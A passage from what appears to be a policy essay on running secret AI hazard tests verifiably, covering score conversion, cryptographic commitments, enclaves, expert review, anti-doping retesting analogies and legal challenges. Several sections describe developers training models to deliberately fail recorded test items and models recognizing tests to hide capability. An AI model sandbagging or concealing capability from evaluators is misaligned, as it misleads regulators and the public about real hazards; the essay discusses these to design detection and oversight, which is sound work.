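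The 62% estimate has a 95% interval of about 57% to 67%, allowing for chance in both the new model's score and the reference models' scores. Most of this uncertainty comes from the new model's 500 answers, so five reference models are enough for this purpose, provided that the change in difficulty is the same for all models.

That assumption can fail. Suppose the new set contains many items on a laboratory technique that became common only after the reference models were trained. The reference models would do badly on those items, while a newer model might answer them easily. The conversion would treat the whole set as harder and make the newer model look more dangerous than it is. To reduce this risk, the custodian can keep the mix of topics constant and check whether scores drop by the same amount for older and newer reference models. The best reference models are those that score near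 the threshold, because small errors in the conversion matter most there.

### Why repeated items are risky anchors

Examination boards often make scores comparable by using anchor items, which are questions that appear in both the old and the new test. If this year's candidates do as well on the anchors as last year's candidates did but worse on the rest of the test, the new questions are probably harder than the ones they replaced. This method doesn't require giving anyone the complete old test again.

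Anchors are the items in a hazard test that developers are most likely to have seen, because they appear in set after set. Suppose a new set has 100 anchors and 400 new items that are exactly as hard as the anchors. A model could answer 64% of either group, but its developer recorded the anchors in an earlier run and trained the model to score only 45% on them. A custodian who relied on this model's results would conclude that the new items were much easier than the anchors, and would convert the model's 64% on the new items to 45% on the old scale. By manipulating the model's answers to a fifth of the items, the developer would have hidden the ability it showed on the other four fifths. Leaked anchor answers would have the opposite effect and make the new items look too hard.

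The custodian can avoid this by estimating the change in difficulty only with reference models, never with the tested model. The reference models should have published weights, so that the custodian can run them on its own machines without showing the items to anyone. If it downloaded the weights before the experts wrote the items, the models cannot have trained on those items. The reference models can answer both sets in full, so the conversion doesn't need anchors. A few repeated items are still useful for detecting developers that train on recorded items.

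Errors can also build up over several renewals. With five reference models, each conversion has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points near the threshold. If the custodian links the second set to the first, the third to the second and so on, the margin after four renewals is about 5 points. The custodian can prevent this by running the same reference models on every new set and comparing the results directly with those from the first set. When those models become too weak to be informative, the custodian can add newer ones and test both groups on the same set for a while.

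Replacing the language model that grades the answers can look like a change in difficulty, because a stricter grader will lower scores even if the questions stay the same. The custodian should therefore save the reference models' answers to the old set and have the new grader mark them again before comparing the two sets.

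## Letting outsiders check a test they cannot see

Suppose the custodian announces that a model scored 62% on the secret half of the troubleshooting test, and a regulator restricts the model as a result. The developer, its competitors and the public have to accept the score without reading the 500 items. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that a network of evaluation bodies from nine countries and the European Union agrees that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. The members have not settled what evaluators should share and what they should withhold.

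The table lists five claims that an outsider would want to check.

| Claim | What can support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The items existed before the test | A commitment with an independent date | Whether anyone leaked them |
| Every developer faced the same or equivalent items | Fingerprint checks during each run, a public random draw, reference models | Whether one developer had seen them before |
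| The grading was right | An attestation or proof that the agreed grader ran, and re-marking by a second laboratory | Whether the answer key is correct |
| The items are sound | Expert review, release of retired items | Faults that the experts miss |
| The score measures the hazard | Studies comparing scores with real tasks | How far those tasks resemble an attack |

Cryptography can show that a file has not changed and that a particular program processed it. The last two claims in the table depend entirely on human judgment, because cryptography can't show that an answer key is correct or that skill at rescuing yeast cultures is related to the ability to make a weapon.

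### Committing to the items in advance

A custodian that could rewrite items after seeing a model's answers could make any company pass or fail. A commitment prevents this without revealing the items. For the troubleshooting test, it would work like this:

1. The custodian adds a long random text, called a salt, to each item with its answer key, and computes a fingerprint of the result.
2. Before the first test, it publishes the 500 fingerprints and gives copies to several independent bodies, so that it can't backdate the list.
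3. It runs the test.
4. A random draw picks 50 of the 500 positions, and the custodian reveals the item, answer key and salt for each.
5. Anyone can recompute the 50 fingerprints and compare them with the published list. A changed item will not match.

Without the salt, a developer that guessed the exact wording of an item could confirm the guess by computing the item's fingerprint and looking for it in the list. The custodian fingerprints each item separately because outsiders would need to see every item to check a single fingerprint of the whole file.

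*Hashmarks* (2023) proposes a different use of fingerprints, with public questions and hidden answers. Experts write questions and then answer each other's. An auditor who sees only fingerprints of the answers keeps the questions on which the experts agree. This checks the answer keys without giving the auditor a copy. However, the salt is the public question, so anyone can try short answers until one matches. Another weakness is that a correct answer in different words will not match.

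Suppose the custodian replaced 25 of the 500 items after publishing the fingerprints. The chance that a draw of 50 contains at least one of them is

1 − C(475, 50)/C(500, 50) ≈ 93%,

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* items from *n*. Smaller changes are harder to catch. To bring a model down from 310 correct answers to 299, just below the threshold, the custodian would have to replace only 11 items that the model had answered correctly. Revealing 50 items would expose this 69% of the time, and revealing 100 would expose it 92% of the time. But every item revealed to the public is lost to future tests.

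These figures assume that outsiders know which items the model answered. A dishonest custodian could test the model on other items and then reveal the original ones. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) warn in *TRUCE* that the owner of a private test could show auditors a good dataset and evaluate models on a poor one. Someone other than the custodian therefore needs a record of the questions used in the test. If the test ran on the developer's servers, the developer has one. In an enclave, the software can compare each of the 500 items with its fingerprint as the item loads, so the sample is unnecessary for this purpose.

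A custodian who draws the sample could avoid the items it had changed, and if an auditor draws it, everyone else has to trust the auditor. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, use a randomness beacon, a network of computers that jointly publishes an unpredictable number every three seconds. The custodian registers its fingerprints with several independent servers, and a number that the beacon publishes seconds later determines the sample. The draw is fair if the beacon is sound and at least one of the required servers is honest.

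A custodian could still register the same items several times with different salts and show outsiders only the most favorable draw. With 25 bad items, five attempts would raise its chance of escaping detection from 7% to 29%. Karamuk and colleagues therefore require the parties to agree on a name for the commitment in advance, and each server accepts only one list under that name. Auditors also check directly with the servers what the custodian registered, so the custodian can't hide an unfavorable draw. The researchers have tried the system only on local servers, and its intended first use, a video benchmark shared by several institutions, has yet to produce results.

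A custodian could use the same beacon to choose which committed items each developer gets, so that nobody could accuse the custodian of saving the hard items for a particular company.

### Proving which model and grader ran

An attestation from an enclave, like the one in the Gemini pilot that Trask and colleagues describe, can show that an agreed program processed the committed items, but outsiders still have to trust the chip's maker. In tests by Rajore and colleagues, an enclave slowed the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by only about 1%.

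Cryptographic methods can remove that dependence, but they take more time and data transfer. Rajore and colleagues also tried secure multi-party computation, in which the developer's and custodian's machines calculate the result together by exchanging scrambled messages, without either side seeing the other's data. This took 12.3 seconds per item instead of 0.05. For a set of 5,153 items, the machines would have to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes. The version they used also assumes that both sides follow the protocol.

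A zero-knowledge proof is meant to convince people who distrust the developer. The developer publishes a commitment to its model's weights and later proves that this model produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used such proofs to certify a private model's score on public test data. The method was impractical for large models because the proofs took too much computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed 388 seconds to prove a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model.

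By November 2026, proofs covered much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces the FlashProve system. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents another system and compares it with FlashProve, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a third approach. The table gives costs per proof or per token (a word or part of a word).

| System | Model | Cost of proving, on one graphics processor | Hides the weights |
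|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | 1 second per 111 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds for one proof | Yes |

At these rates, FlashProve could handle 500 multiple-choice items of up to 1,024 tokens each in about 77 minutes. Sable would need about 13 hours and $32 for 500 items of up to 4,096 tokens each, including the answers. Time and money are no longer serious obstacles for a short question test. They may still be obstacles for tests of agents, which can work through far more text than the 16,384 tokens in Sable's longest measured run. By default, FlashProve checks only one token of output per proof, which is enough for a multiple-choice letter but not for a written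 diagnosis.

A more basic problem is that whoever makes the proof needs both the weights and the questions. If the developer makes the proof on its own machines, it can read the secret questions. The proof prevents the developer from substituting a weaker model, but keeping the questions secret still requires an enclave or something similar.

FlashProve and Sable also work with a modified version of the model, not the one the public uses. Ordinary models use arithmetic whose rounding can vary between runs, so both systems substitute a version that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, the substitute's most likely next token differed from the original's 13.7% of the time, and it scored 81.8% on MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original. A loss of 1.4 points equals seven items on the troubleshooting test, and a developer that wants a low score would have no reason to object. The custodian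 would have to run the ordinary model as well and report any difference.

Song avoids the replacement by proving randomly chosen pieces of the ordinary computation. The default settings are meant to catch large-scale substitution, and they tolerate errors in just under half of the work. That is too loose for a test where a few wrong answers can change the verdict. For now, an enclave is the more practical choice for hazard tests.

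### Review by people

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose discussions UK AISI summarized, has also issued advice for outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 best-practice document. It recommends reading test items by hand where possible, comparing automated graders with human judgments on a representative sample, and keeping full logs of the model's answers and the grader's verdicts. Evaluators should adjust prompts and settings on items that don't count toward the reported score. The custodian of the troubleshooting test can use the published half for these adjustments and save the secret half for the final run.

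The document advises evaluators who use existing capability tests. It does not cover test construction, agent tasks, or tests of how a model tends to behave. The custodian of a hazard test therefore has to extend its advice, especially since the public can't inspect the test items.

The closest substitute is a group of expert reviewers who swear to keep the items secret but are free to publish their conclusions. They don't all have to read the whole test. Rajore and colleagues calculate that if reviewers check 100 random items and find nothing wrong, at least 95% of the set is sound, with a 0.6% risk of error. This assumes that the reviewers recognize every bad item they read. The custodian should not be able to choose the reviewers by itself or veto their report, because it benefits from a favorable one.

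The custodian can also publish statistics on the test's reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent the results are, for example how often two experts mark the same answer differently, or how much a model's score changes when the test is repeated. Validity is whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers could study this by checking whether models with higher scores give novices more help with real laboratory work. Reliability is much easier to measure, but a perfectly reliable test can still be wrong, because a mistaken answer key produces the same mistake every time.

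A second laboratory that repeats the test on the same items can catch errors in the set-up. The network's document warns that the same model can perform differently depending on who hosts it, because of compressed weights, shorter limits on text or badly formatted prompts. If one laboratory reports 58% and another 63%, at least one may have a faulty set-up, and comparing their logs should help show which. Repeating the test will not reveal bad items, since both laboratories use the same ones.

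Outsiders can do some checking themselves with reference models. Anyone can run a model with published weights on the 500 published items. If they get 55% and the custodian reports 47% for the same model on the same items, somebody has made a mistake. The custodian can also publish the model's score on the secret half. If the model is older than the items, its two scores should differ by no more than about 6 points. A larger gap would suggest that the custodian did not divide the items at random.

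When the custodian retires a set, it can use the commitment to prove that the items it releases are the ones it registered before the test. It should release all the harmless items or a random sample of them, rather than pick its best. If experts find faults in 15 of 100 randomly chosen items, between 9% and 23% of the harmless items were probably faulty. However, this information arrives after regulators have acted on the scores.

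### Would sworn reviewers have caught the faults in SWE-bench Pro?

The most serious objection to secrecy is that it hides bad items, which can make a dangerous model look safe. If 30% of the troubleshooting items had wrong answer keys, so that correct answers were marked wrong, a model would have to get 86% of the other items right to reach the 60% threshold for restrictions. A model that answered 85% of the sound items correctly would score 59.5% and face no restrictions.

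A fault rate of 30% is realistic, as OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro showed. The best models had gone from solving 23.3% of its 731 public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's automated filter examined the tasks, the models' attempts and the tests that graded them, and flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 counted as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between these two figures.

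The auditors found four types of fault. Two of them, overly strict tests and incomplete descriptions, were familiar from SWE-bench Verified. The other two were descriptions that pointed toward the wrong behavior and lenient tests that accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers considered leniency the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher.

The true rate could be higher or lower than 30%. OpenAI did not review the 445 unflagged tasks as closely, so it may have missed some faults. But the engineers saw only suspicious tasks and could consult the filter's analysis after forming their own view, which may have made them readier to find fault. A model can also pass some broken tasks. One that solves 80.3% of all the tasks must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agents and researcher judged broken.

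OpenAI's method did not require the tasks to be public, so engineers bound by confidentiality agreements could probably have found most of these faults. With 30% of tasks broken, a random sample of ten would have had a 97% chance of including at least one broken task. Epoch AI also corrected FrontierMath, a mostly secret test, after a review found errors in 42% of it. But nobody has compared secret and open review on the same items.

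If SWE-bench Pro had been secret, it is unclear whether anyone would have carried out the review. Scale AI had all the tasks before it released them, and the faults remained. Expert review had not kept faulty tasks out of SWE-bench Verified either. Because SWE-bench Pro was published, OpenAI could examine it without anyone's permission and announce what it found. OpenAI also had its own reasons to care about the scores and the money to investigate. A secret test needs rules that provide the same opportunity, such as a fixed date for each review, a budget that the custodian can't cut and a duty to publish the fault rate.

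Open scrutiny might also work less well for a hazard test than it did for SWE-bench Pro. Developers want high scores on a coding benchmark, so they have a reason to report tasks that wrongly fail their models. On a hazard test, they benefit from low scores, and therefore from items that nobody can answer. They would be more likely to report items that are too lenient, and correcting only those would push scores down further. Independent reviewers should look for both kinds of fault.

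Reviewers need the models' answers as well as the items. OpenAI's filter used failed attempts to find suspicious tasks, and when every strong model gives the same "wrong" answer to an item, the answer key is often wrong. AI agents can help, but the custodian has to run them on its own machines or in an enclave.

The custodian can measure how thorough the reviewers are by planting faulty items. Suppose it secretly adds 20 to the items they read, and they find 14 of these along with 60 genuinely faulty ones. If the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the genuine ones, the reviewers catch about 70%, and the test had roughly 86 faulty items before any were planted. Outsiders can use that estimate without reading any of the items, as long as someone other than the custodian confirms which faults it planted.

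## Stored samples and undisclosed detection methods in anti-doping

Reviewers and second laboratories can find only the faults that current methods reveal. Anti-doping authorities can also keep an athlete's sample and test it again years later, when laboratories can detect more.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) publishes the list of banned substances, but much of the enforcement is hidden. Testers come without warning, and a laboratory may be able to detect a drug that athletes believe to be undetectable. WADA (2020) notes that samples can stay in storage for up to ten years after the first analysis and keep the same legal force. An athlete who dopes therefore has to evade both current detection methods and any that laboratories develop over the next decade.

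### From the sample to the ban

Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier with two Olympic gold medals, went through the whole process in 2011. The steps below come from the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*.

1. On January 29, a WADA official took blood and urine from Veerpalu at a sports center in Estonia, outside competition.
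2. The blood was divided into an A sample for the first analysis and a B sample for confirmation.
3. A WADA-accredited laboratory in Cologne received the samples two days later. By February 11 it had screened the A sample for growth hormone and confirmed the result with two separate test kits.
4. On April 6 the laboratory opened the B sample while a biotechnology expert watched on Veerpalu's behalf. It was positive too.
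5. In August the International Ski Federation's doping panel banned him for three years, and he appealed.

Under WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* (2021), WADA and the organization that ordered the collection can each have a stored sample analyzed again at any time, even after a negative result. Other organizations need permission from one of the two.

The B sample protects against laboratory mix-ups and contamination, but not against a badly chosen limit, because both samples contain the same person's blood.

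### Retesting the Beijing and London samples

In 2009, the International Olympic Committee (IOC) retested some samples from the 2008 Beijing Games, and in 2015 it retested some from the 2012 London Games. These two rounds led to sanctions against six athletes, according to the IOC (2017). Much larger rounds followed in 2016. *Banned substances found in 23 London 2012 samples after reanalysis* (Meje) reports that the IOC chose 265 London samples based on intelligence and found banned substances in samples from 23 athletes. The Beijing program ended when the time limit for bringing cases ran out.

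The International Testing Agency (ITA) took over the work in 2018. According to its full account of the London program, *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022), the IOC and ITA retested 2,727 samples from athletes of 121 countries and established 73 violations. Weightlifters committed 36 of them and track and field athletes 28. The IOC withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46, more than it withdrew because disqualifying a gold medalist can move several athletes up a place.

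Most of the 73 cases involved anabolic steroids that the laboratories had missed in 2012 and later found with a new test for long-term metabolites, which the body makes from a steroid and which remain detectable long after the drug has gone. The retesting continued until 2020, when the eight-year limit on retesting London samples expired, and some legal proceedings lasted longer. The limit is now ten years for samples collected since 2015.

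The number of violations found depended on which samples were retested as well as on the detection method. The Bridge reports that the first 500 or so London retests produced 48 violations, or almost one in ten. The remaining 2,200 or so therefore produced 25, or about one in 90. The early retests came during the investigation of Russia's state-run manipulation of doping controls, when investigators had good reasons to suspect particular athletes. Because suspicion influenced which samples were retested, the overall rate of 2.7% is not an estimate of how many athletes doped in London.

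The ITA describes retesting as an extra layer of deterrence. The London figures cannot confirm this, because nobody knows how many athletes would have doped if their samples had not been stored for retesting.

### CERA at the 2008 Tour de France

EPO is a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, and endurance athletes have long abused it. In 2007 the drug company Roche began selling CERA, a longer-lasting version, in Europe. During the 2008 Tour de France, the Italian rider Riccardo Riccò tested positive for CERA. WADA had not announced that a test existed, according to VeloNews' *Riccardo Riccò tests positive; Saunier Duval team withdraws from Tour de France*. Cycling Weekly's *CERA* (2008) adds that riders seem to have believed laboratories could not find the drug, although WADA was known to be working on a test.

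A story soon spread that Roche had put a secret molecule into CERA to make it traceable. BikeRadar's *Tour update* reports that WADA denied this and explained that Roche had been cooperating with the agency since 2004 and had supplied the drug well before it went on sale. The ban on the drug and the search for a test were therefore public, but riders did not know that the search had succeeded.

The test could surprise riders only once, because they all knew about it after Riccò's result. But they could not change the samples already in storage. Two more riders, Stefan Schumacher and Bernhard Kohl, tested positive when laboratories reanalyzed their samples from the 2008 Tour. In 2009 the French anti-doping agency warned roughly 15 riders that it would retest their samples too, according to Cycling Weekly's *2008 Tour samples to be tested for CERA*.

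WADA presented the case as proof that it was ahead of the dopers. Cyclingnews' *CERA's shadow casts doubt* points out that CERA had been on sale for almost a year before anyone tested positive, so riders could have used it in the 2007 Vuelta a España and at that year's world championships. Retesting can help with such a gap only if someone kept the right samples.

### Berry's criticism of the statistics

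If athletes do not know how a test works, they cannot tell how often it is wrong. The biostatistician Donald Berry raised this problem in Nature just before the Beijing Games. His main example was Floyd Landis, who lost his 2006 Tour de France title after a French laboratory reported synthetic testosterone in his urine.

Berry (2008), in *The science of doping*, makes three arguments. The first is that a result can be very rare among innocent people and still not prove guilt. Suppose a suspect's blood type matches the criminal's, and 1 person in 1,000 has that type. In a city of a million people, about 1,000 would match, so without other evidence the chance that this suspect is guilty is about 1 in 1,000. A careless prosecutor may instead put the odds of guilt at 999 to 1.

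The second argument is that repeated testing makes a false positive more likely. Landis gave eight pairs of samples during the race. If a test wrongly flags 1% of clean samples, a clean rider tested eight times has an 8% chance of at least one false positive. Over the whole race, which produced about 126 pairs of samples, the chance of at least one false positive among clean riders rises to 72%.

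The third is that nobody had properly measured the error rate. The laboratory supplied results for 139 samples it had called negative and 27 it had called positive, but nobody knew independently of the test which riders had doped. Berry wanted technicians to test samples from known dopers and known non-dopers without being told which was which. An editorial in the same issue supported him and accused the authorities of fostering "a sporting culture of suspicion, secrecy and fear".

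Berry's 1% error rate is an illustration, and the chance of a false positive depends heavily on the true rate. If the rate were 0.01%, the chance of at least one false positive among 126 samples would be only 1.3%. The reliability of a positive result also depends on how common doping is. If 100 of 1,000 tested riders dope, and the test catches half of them and flags 1% of the 900 clean riders, it produces 50 true positives and 9 false ones, so about 85% of positive results are correct. Professional cycling would therefore be much more favorable to the prosecution than the example of the city with a million suspects. Neither point meets Berry's demand that laboratories measure their error rates.

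Nature printed three letters in reply. Sottas, Saudan and colleagues (2008) argued in *Doping* that testing had already undergone a paradigm shift, while Matthew Fero complained that ignorance of basic statistics is too common. Larry Bowers, chief scientist of the US Anti-Doping Agency, defended the international anti-doping system in *The International Antidoping System and Why It Works*. The Ski Federation later said in the Veerpalu case that it would be unethical to give elite athletes growth hormone just to obtain known positive samples.

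### The Veerpalu case

Growth hormone is hard to test for because everyone's body makes it in bursts. The amount in the blood can vary 500-fold within a day, so a high level doesn't prove doping. The test that caught Veerpalu instead measures the ratio between forms of the hormone. Natural growth hormone is a mixture of several forms, while the injected drug contains only one, so an injection raises the proportion of that form. The laboratory measures the ratio with two kits that use different antibodies, and a violation requires both samples to exceed the limit on both kits.

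WADA set these limits so that only 1 clean athlete in 10,000 would exceed them. The table shows the limits for men and the results of three athletes who challenged the test.

| | Kit 1 | Kit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit published in 2010 | 1.81 | 1.68 |
| Veerpalu, A sample | 2.62 | 3.07 |
| Veerpalu, B sample | 2.73 | 2.00 |
| Sinkewitz, A sample | 2.45 | 2.43 |
| Sinkewitz, B sample | 3.16 | 2.34 |
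| Lallukka, A sample | 3.74 | 2.82 |
| Lallukka, B sample | 3.44 | 2.65 |
| Limit as revised in 2014 | 1.81 | 1.87 |

Veerpalu asked for the kits and the data behind them so that his experts could check the test. The Ski Federation refused, arguing that anyone with a kit could work out how to dope without being caught, which is why only WADA-accredited laboratories could buy them. Independent experts and WADA-accredited laboratories had instead reviewed the test for WADA, partly with blind samples, and the test's developers had described how it worked in a peer-reviewed journal.

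The Court of Arbitration for Sport accepted this arrangement. Its three arbitrators found that the test was reliable, that the article disclosed its essentials, that WADA had struck a reasonable balance, and that no rule required WADA to publish the underlying data. They also rejected an objection to the scientists who invented the test making the kits and testifying for the federation.

However, the federation failed, for three reasons, to prove the limits reliable to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

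WADA had collected 300 samples for its first study, but many contained too little hormone to use. It also found that athletes of African and European descent had different ratios, so it calculated limits for each group and adopted the higher ones to be cautious. The published limits were therefore based on results from 45 men for one kit and 48 for the other. These samples were too small to measure directly how often a 1-in-10,000 event occurs, so WADA extrapolated from a curve fitted to the data. Even if the curve had the right shape, a limit estimated from 45 results could wrongly flag anywhere from about 1 clean athlete in 500 to fewer than 1 in 300,000.

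WADA left some results out of its later studies because they looked suspicious. Leaving them out can be sensible, since a doped athlete's result would raise the limit. But the panel could not establish which results WADA had left out or why, so it could not check the calculation.

The federation's experts first testified that WADA had used a lognormal curve throughout. Six months after the hearing, the federation disclosed that the lognormal curve had not fitted the data from the two later studies and that WADA had switched to a gamma curve. The panel thought the lognormal curve would have produced significantly higher limits from the same data. It did not accuse anyone of trying to mislead it, but noted that nobody outside WADA and the federation knew exactly how the limits had been calculated.

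In March 2013 the panel lifted the ban, although it saw "many factors" suggesting that Veerpalu had taken growth hormone.

FasterSkier reports that WADA was "deeply disappointed" but promised to establish the limits again. Routine testing for growth hormone stopped for more than a year, according to Owen's *Human growth hormone testing poised to resume*. Two independent teams of statisticians, from Montreal and Paris, analyzed 21,943 blood samples, listed their exclusions and had their work peer-reviewed. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Arbitration CAS 2014/A/3488 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Juha Lallukka* (2014) gives the revised limits in the table. Cyclingnews' *WADA asks for retrospective human growth hormone testing* gives slightly higher limits, 1.84 and 1.91.

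The new studies showed that the old limit for the second kit had been too low, so the panel's doubts were justified. But all four of Veerpalu's results also exceed the new limits. WADA was probably right about Veerpalu, but it lost the case because it could not show how it had set the old limits.

The next two athletes, the cyclist Patrik Sinkewitz and the Finnish skier Juha Lallukka, lost their cases. The arbitrators said that Sinkewitz's results, unlike Veerpalu's, were not borderline. That distinction depends on the B samples, since Veerpalu's A sample had higher ratios than Sinkewitz's on both kits. In Lallukka's case, WADA used the new study to defend a 2011 result. Lallukka objected that this applied a new rule to an old test. The panel replied that the limits are evidence about whether an athlete doped, and that the rule against retroactive law does not cover evidence.

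Since 2015, WADA's rules have also required arbitrators to presume that a method or limit is valid if WADA approved it after consulting scientists and it has passed peer review. To challenge that presumption, an athlete must first notify WADA and then prove the method or limit invalid. Diathesopoulou, in *From Veerpalu to Lalluka*, welcomes the demand for peer review but doubts that athletes without WADA's laboratories and money can ever overturn the presumption.

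Storing samples made the interruption less harmful. According to Cyclingnews, WADA reminded anti-doping organizations in 2014 to test any blood they had stored for growth hormone analysis.

### Storing AI models for later tests

The following scheme for AI extrapolates from anti-doping practices in sport. When a model is given an official hazard test, the developer would deposit a sealed copy with a custodian, who could test it again later. The deposit would need to include more than the model.

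| What to store | What a later tester could do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights of the public model, and the code that runs them | Put new items to the model that people actually used |
| Weights of the version without refusal training | Measure hidden capability with better prompts and tools |
| Instructions, filters, tools and settings | Recreate the conditions of the official test |
| Transcripts of the official test, with the grades | Mark old answers with a better grader, or search them for signs that the model recognized the test |

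Storing a model is cheap, since even one with a trillion parameters fits on a single hard drive. Protecting the weights from thieves for ten years is much more expensive, and developers would be reluctant to hand them over. The developer could instead keep the encrypted file while the custodian holds one of the two keys needed to open it. A commitment published at the time of the official test would stop the developer from replacing the file. The developer could still delete it, so the rules should treat a missing file the way anti-doping rules treat an athlete's refusal to give a sample.

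#### What storage would add

A stored model cannot train on test items that experts write after it is deposited, so the custodian can publish those items before using them. This largely removes the conflict between secrecy and openness for stored models.

Suppose a model scored 55% on the secret troubleshooting items, below the 60% threshold, and the developer released it. A year later, experts write 500 new items. The custodian publishes them with their answer keys, outsiders correct the mistakes, and tests on reference models confirm that the new set is as hard as the old one. The stored model is then tested on the new set without internet access and scores 64%. The gap is too large to be luck. Either the developer had seen the secret items and trained the model to fail them, or the first test was badly run. Only dangerous items would still have to stay secret.

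Storage also makes undisclosed detection methods more useful. Before submitting a model, a developer can test it with every known method of detecting suppressed knowledge and keep adjusting it until none of them finds anything. Athletes have no such access to a sealed sample, and WADA keeps the growth hormone kits away from them so that they cannot test themselves in advance. But a developer cannot prepare a deposited model for a method not yet invented. For example, a new way of reading a model's internal activity might show that the model contained the knowledge needed to answer questions it got wrong. Such a method would be the counterpart of the steroid test that produced most of the London cases.

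Roche, which made CERA, helped WADA detect it. The company could cooperate freely because it gained nothing from cyclists who escaped detection. An AI custodian may lack such help because an AI developer is in the position of both the manufacturer and the athlete. The developer knows best how someone might hide a capability in its models, but it also has the most to lose by explaining this to a tester.

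#### What a later result could still change

The IOC could take back a medal in 2020 and give it to someone else. A late result about an AI model may come after the damage is done, and its usefulness depends on how the developer released the model:

- **The model still runs on the developer's servers.** The developer can add safeguards or withdraw it, as it could have done at the start.
- **The developer has replaced it.** The result is mainly a warning about the successor, which may share its training data and methods. This will be common, since Meta replaced Muse Spark after about three months.
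- **The developer published the weights.** Nobody can recall the copies. A regulator can still penalize the developer, and potential victims can prepare, but the capability remains available.

Published weights are the easiest to retest, because anyone can keep a copy without a custodian. But finding a hazard later is least useful for these models, because the weights cannot be recalled. A regulator should therefore demand stronger evidence before a developer publishes weights than before it opens a service it can shut down.

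Retesting would also have to happen much sooner than in sport. A custodian could repeat the test with new items one month and six months after release, and again whenever a substantially better method appears. As in London, retesting should start with the most suspicious cases, such as models with an unexplained gap between their published and secret scores.

#### Avoiding the mistakes made in sport

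Retesting with better methods should not mean applying stricter rules. The London program used the latest methods but looked only for substances that were banned in 2012. Similarly, a custodian should judge a stored model by the threshold that applied when it was released, and convert the scores if the new items are harder or easier than the original ones. A developer could then object to the new evidence but not complain that the rules had changed.

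Berry's warning about repeated testing applies fully to stored models, because laboratories can run them any number of times, whereas testing uses up a blood sample. A model that can answer 55% of all possible troubleshooting items has only about a 1.4% chance of reaching 60% on one set of 500. If the custodian tests it with ten different sets over the years, the chance that it reaches 60% at least once is about 13%. If the custodian requires confirmation on another new set, this chance falls to about 0.2%. The second set is better protection than a B sample, since it provides new evidence about what the model can do. But requiring confirmation also makes it easier to miss a model that is only slightly above the threshold.

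AI testers can also meet Berry's main demand, which is so difficult to meet in sport. Doping athletes for an experiment is unethical, but a laboratory can train an open model with a known score to fail certain items. It can then mix 50 such models with 50 unaltered ones and ask testers who do not know which is which to identify the manipulated models. The results would show how often a detection method misses a manipulated model and how often it wrongly flags an unaltered one.

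A custodian that wants its threshold to survive a challenge like Veerpalu's should record how it set the threshold, whose results it used and which results it left out. The number of people also matters, and OpenAI's threshold for TroubleshootingBench, an 80th percentile, was based on only 12 experts. An 80th percentile is far easier to estimate than a 1-in-10,000 limit, but with so few people, one or two unusually good or bad scores could still move it by several points.

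## Contesting a result from a secret test

A developer that fails a secret test has the same problem as Veerpalu: it has to answer evidence it cannot examine. Suppose a model gets 310 of the 500 secret troubleshooting items right, and the regulator forbids its release until the developer adds safeguards. Without seeing the items, the developer can hardly argue that some of them are faulty. It can argue that the whole arrangement is unfair:

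1. A regulator may hold people only to rules they can know.
2. A test that decides whether a developer may release a model works as a rule.
3. Therefore the content of such a test must be public.

Few people would reject premise 1. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed failure to publish the rules among eight ways a ruler can fail to make law at all. The Hangzhou company that failed China's official test without understanding why, and passed after some guessing, had a justified complaint of this kind.

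Premise 2 confuses the rule with the evidence that a particular model falls under it. The rule specifies a hazard, a threshold and a consequence. It requires a developer to add safeguards before releasing a model that can answer 60% of questions like those on the test, which cover 40 listed laboratory techniques. The secret items provide the evidence. Developers have to know the rule but have no right to see the items in advance, just as drivers have to know the speed limit but have no right to know where the police will measure their speed.

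The items can still become the rule in effect if the law defines a dangerous model only as one that fails the test, because then nothing outside the test defines the hazard. The same happens if the answer keys settle questions that the published criteria leave open, such as whether "the yeast needs more air" earns credit when the answer doesn't mention shaking. A developer that doesn't know how hard the questions are can also learn little from a figure of 60%.

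The random split largely solves this last problem. The 500 published items show how hard the questions are and let a developer predict its secret score to within about 6 percentage points. To check for hidden rules, a regulator could ask a second group of experts to write 500 items using only the published material. If several models scored much higher or lower on the new items than on the secret ones, the secret items would contain a requirement that the published material does not convey.

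Premise 1 therefore supports publishing the rule, not the items. A separate principle is that a developer needs a fair chance to challenge the evidence against it. A custodian may be able to satisfy that principle by showing the items to someone other than the developer.

### Free access to European standards

The strongest legal support for premise 2 comes from EU product laws, which state safety requirements in general terms and leave the details to "harmonised standards" written by private standards bodies. Authorities presume that a product meets the law if it follows the standard. johansen.se's *When the technical meets the political* explains that using the standards is voluntary, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow them has to prove compliance another way, which is often costly.

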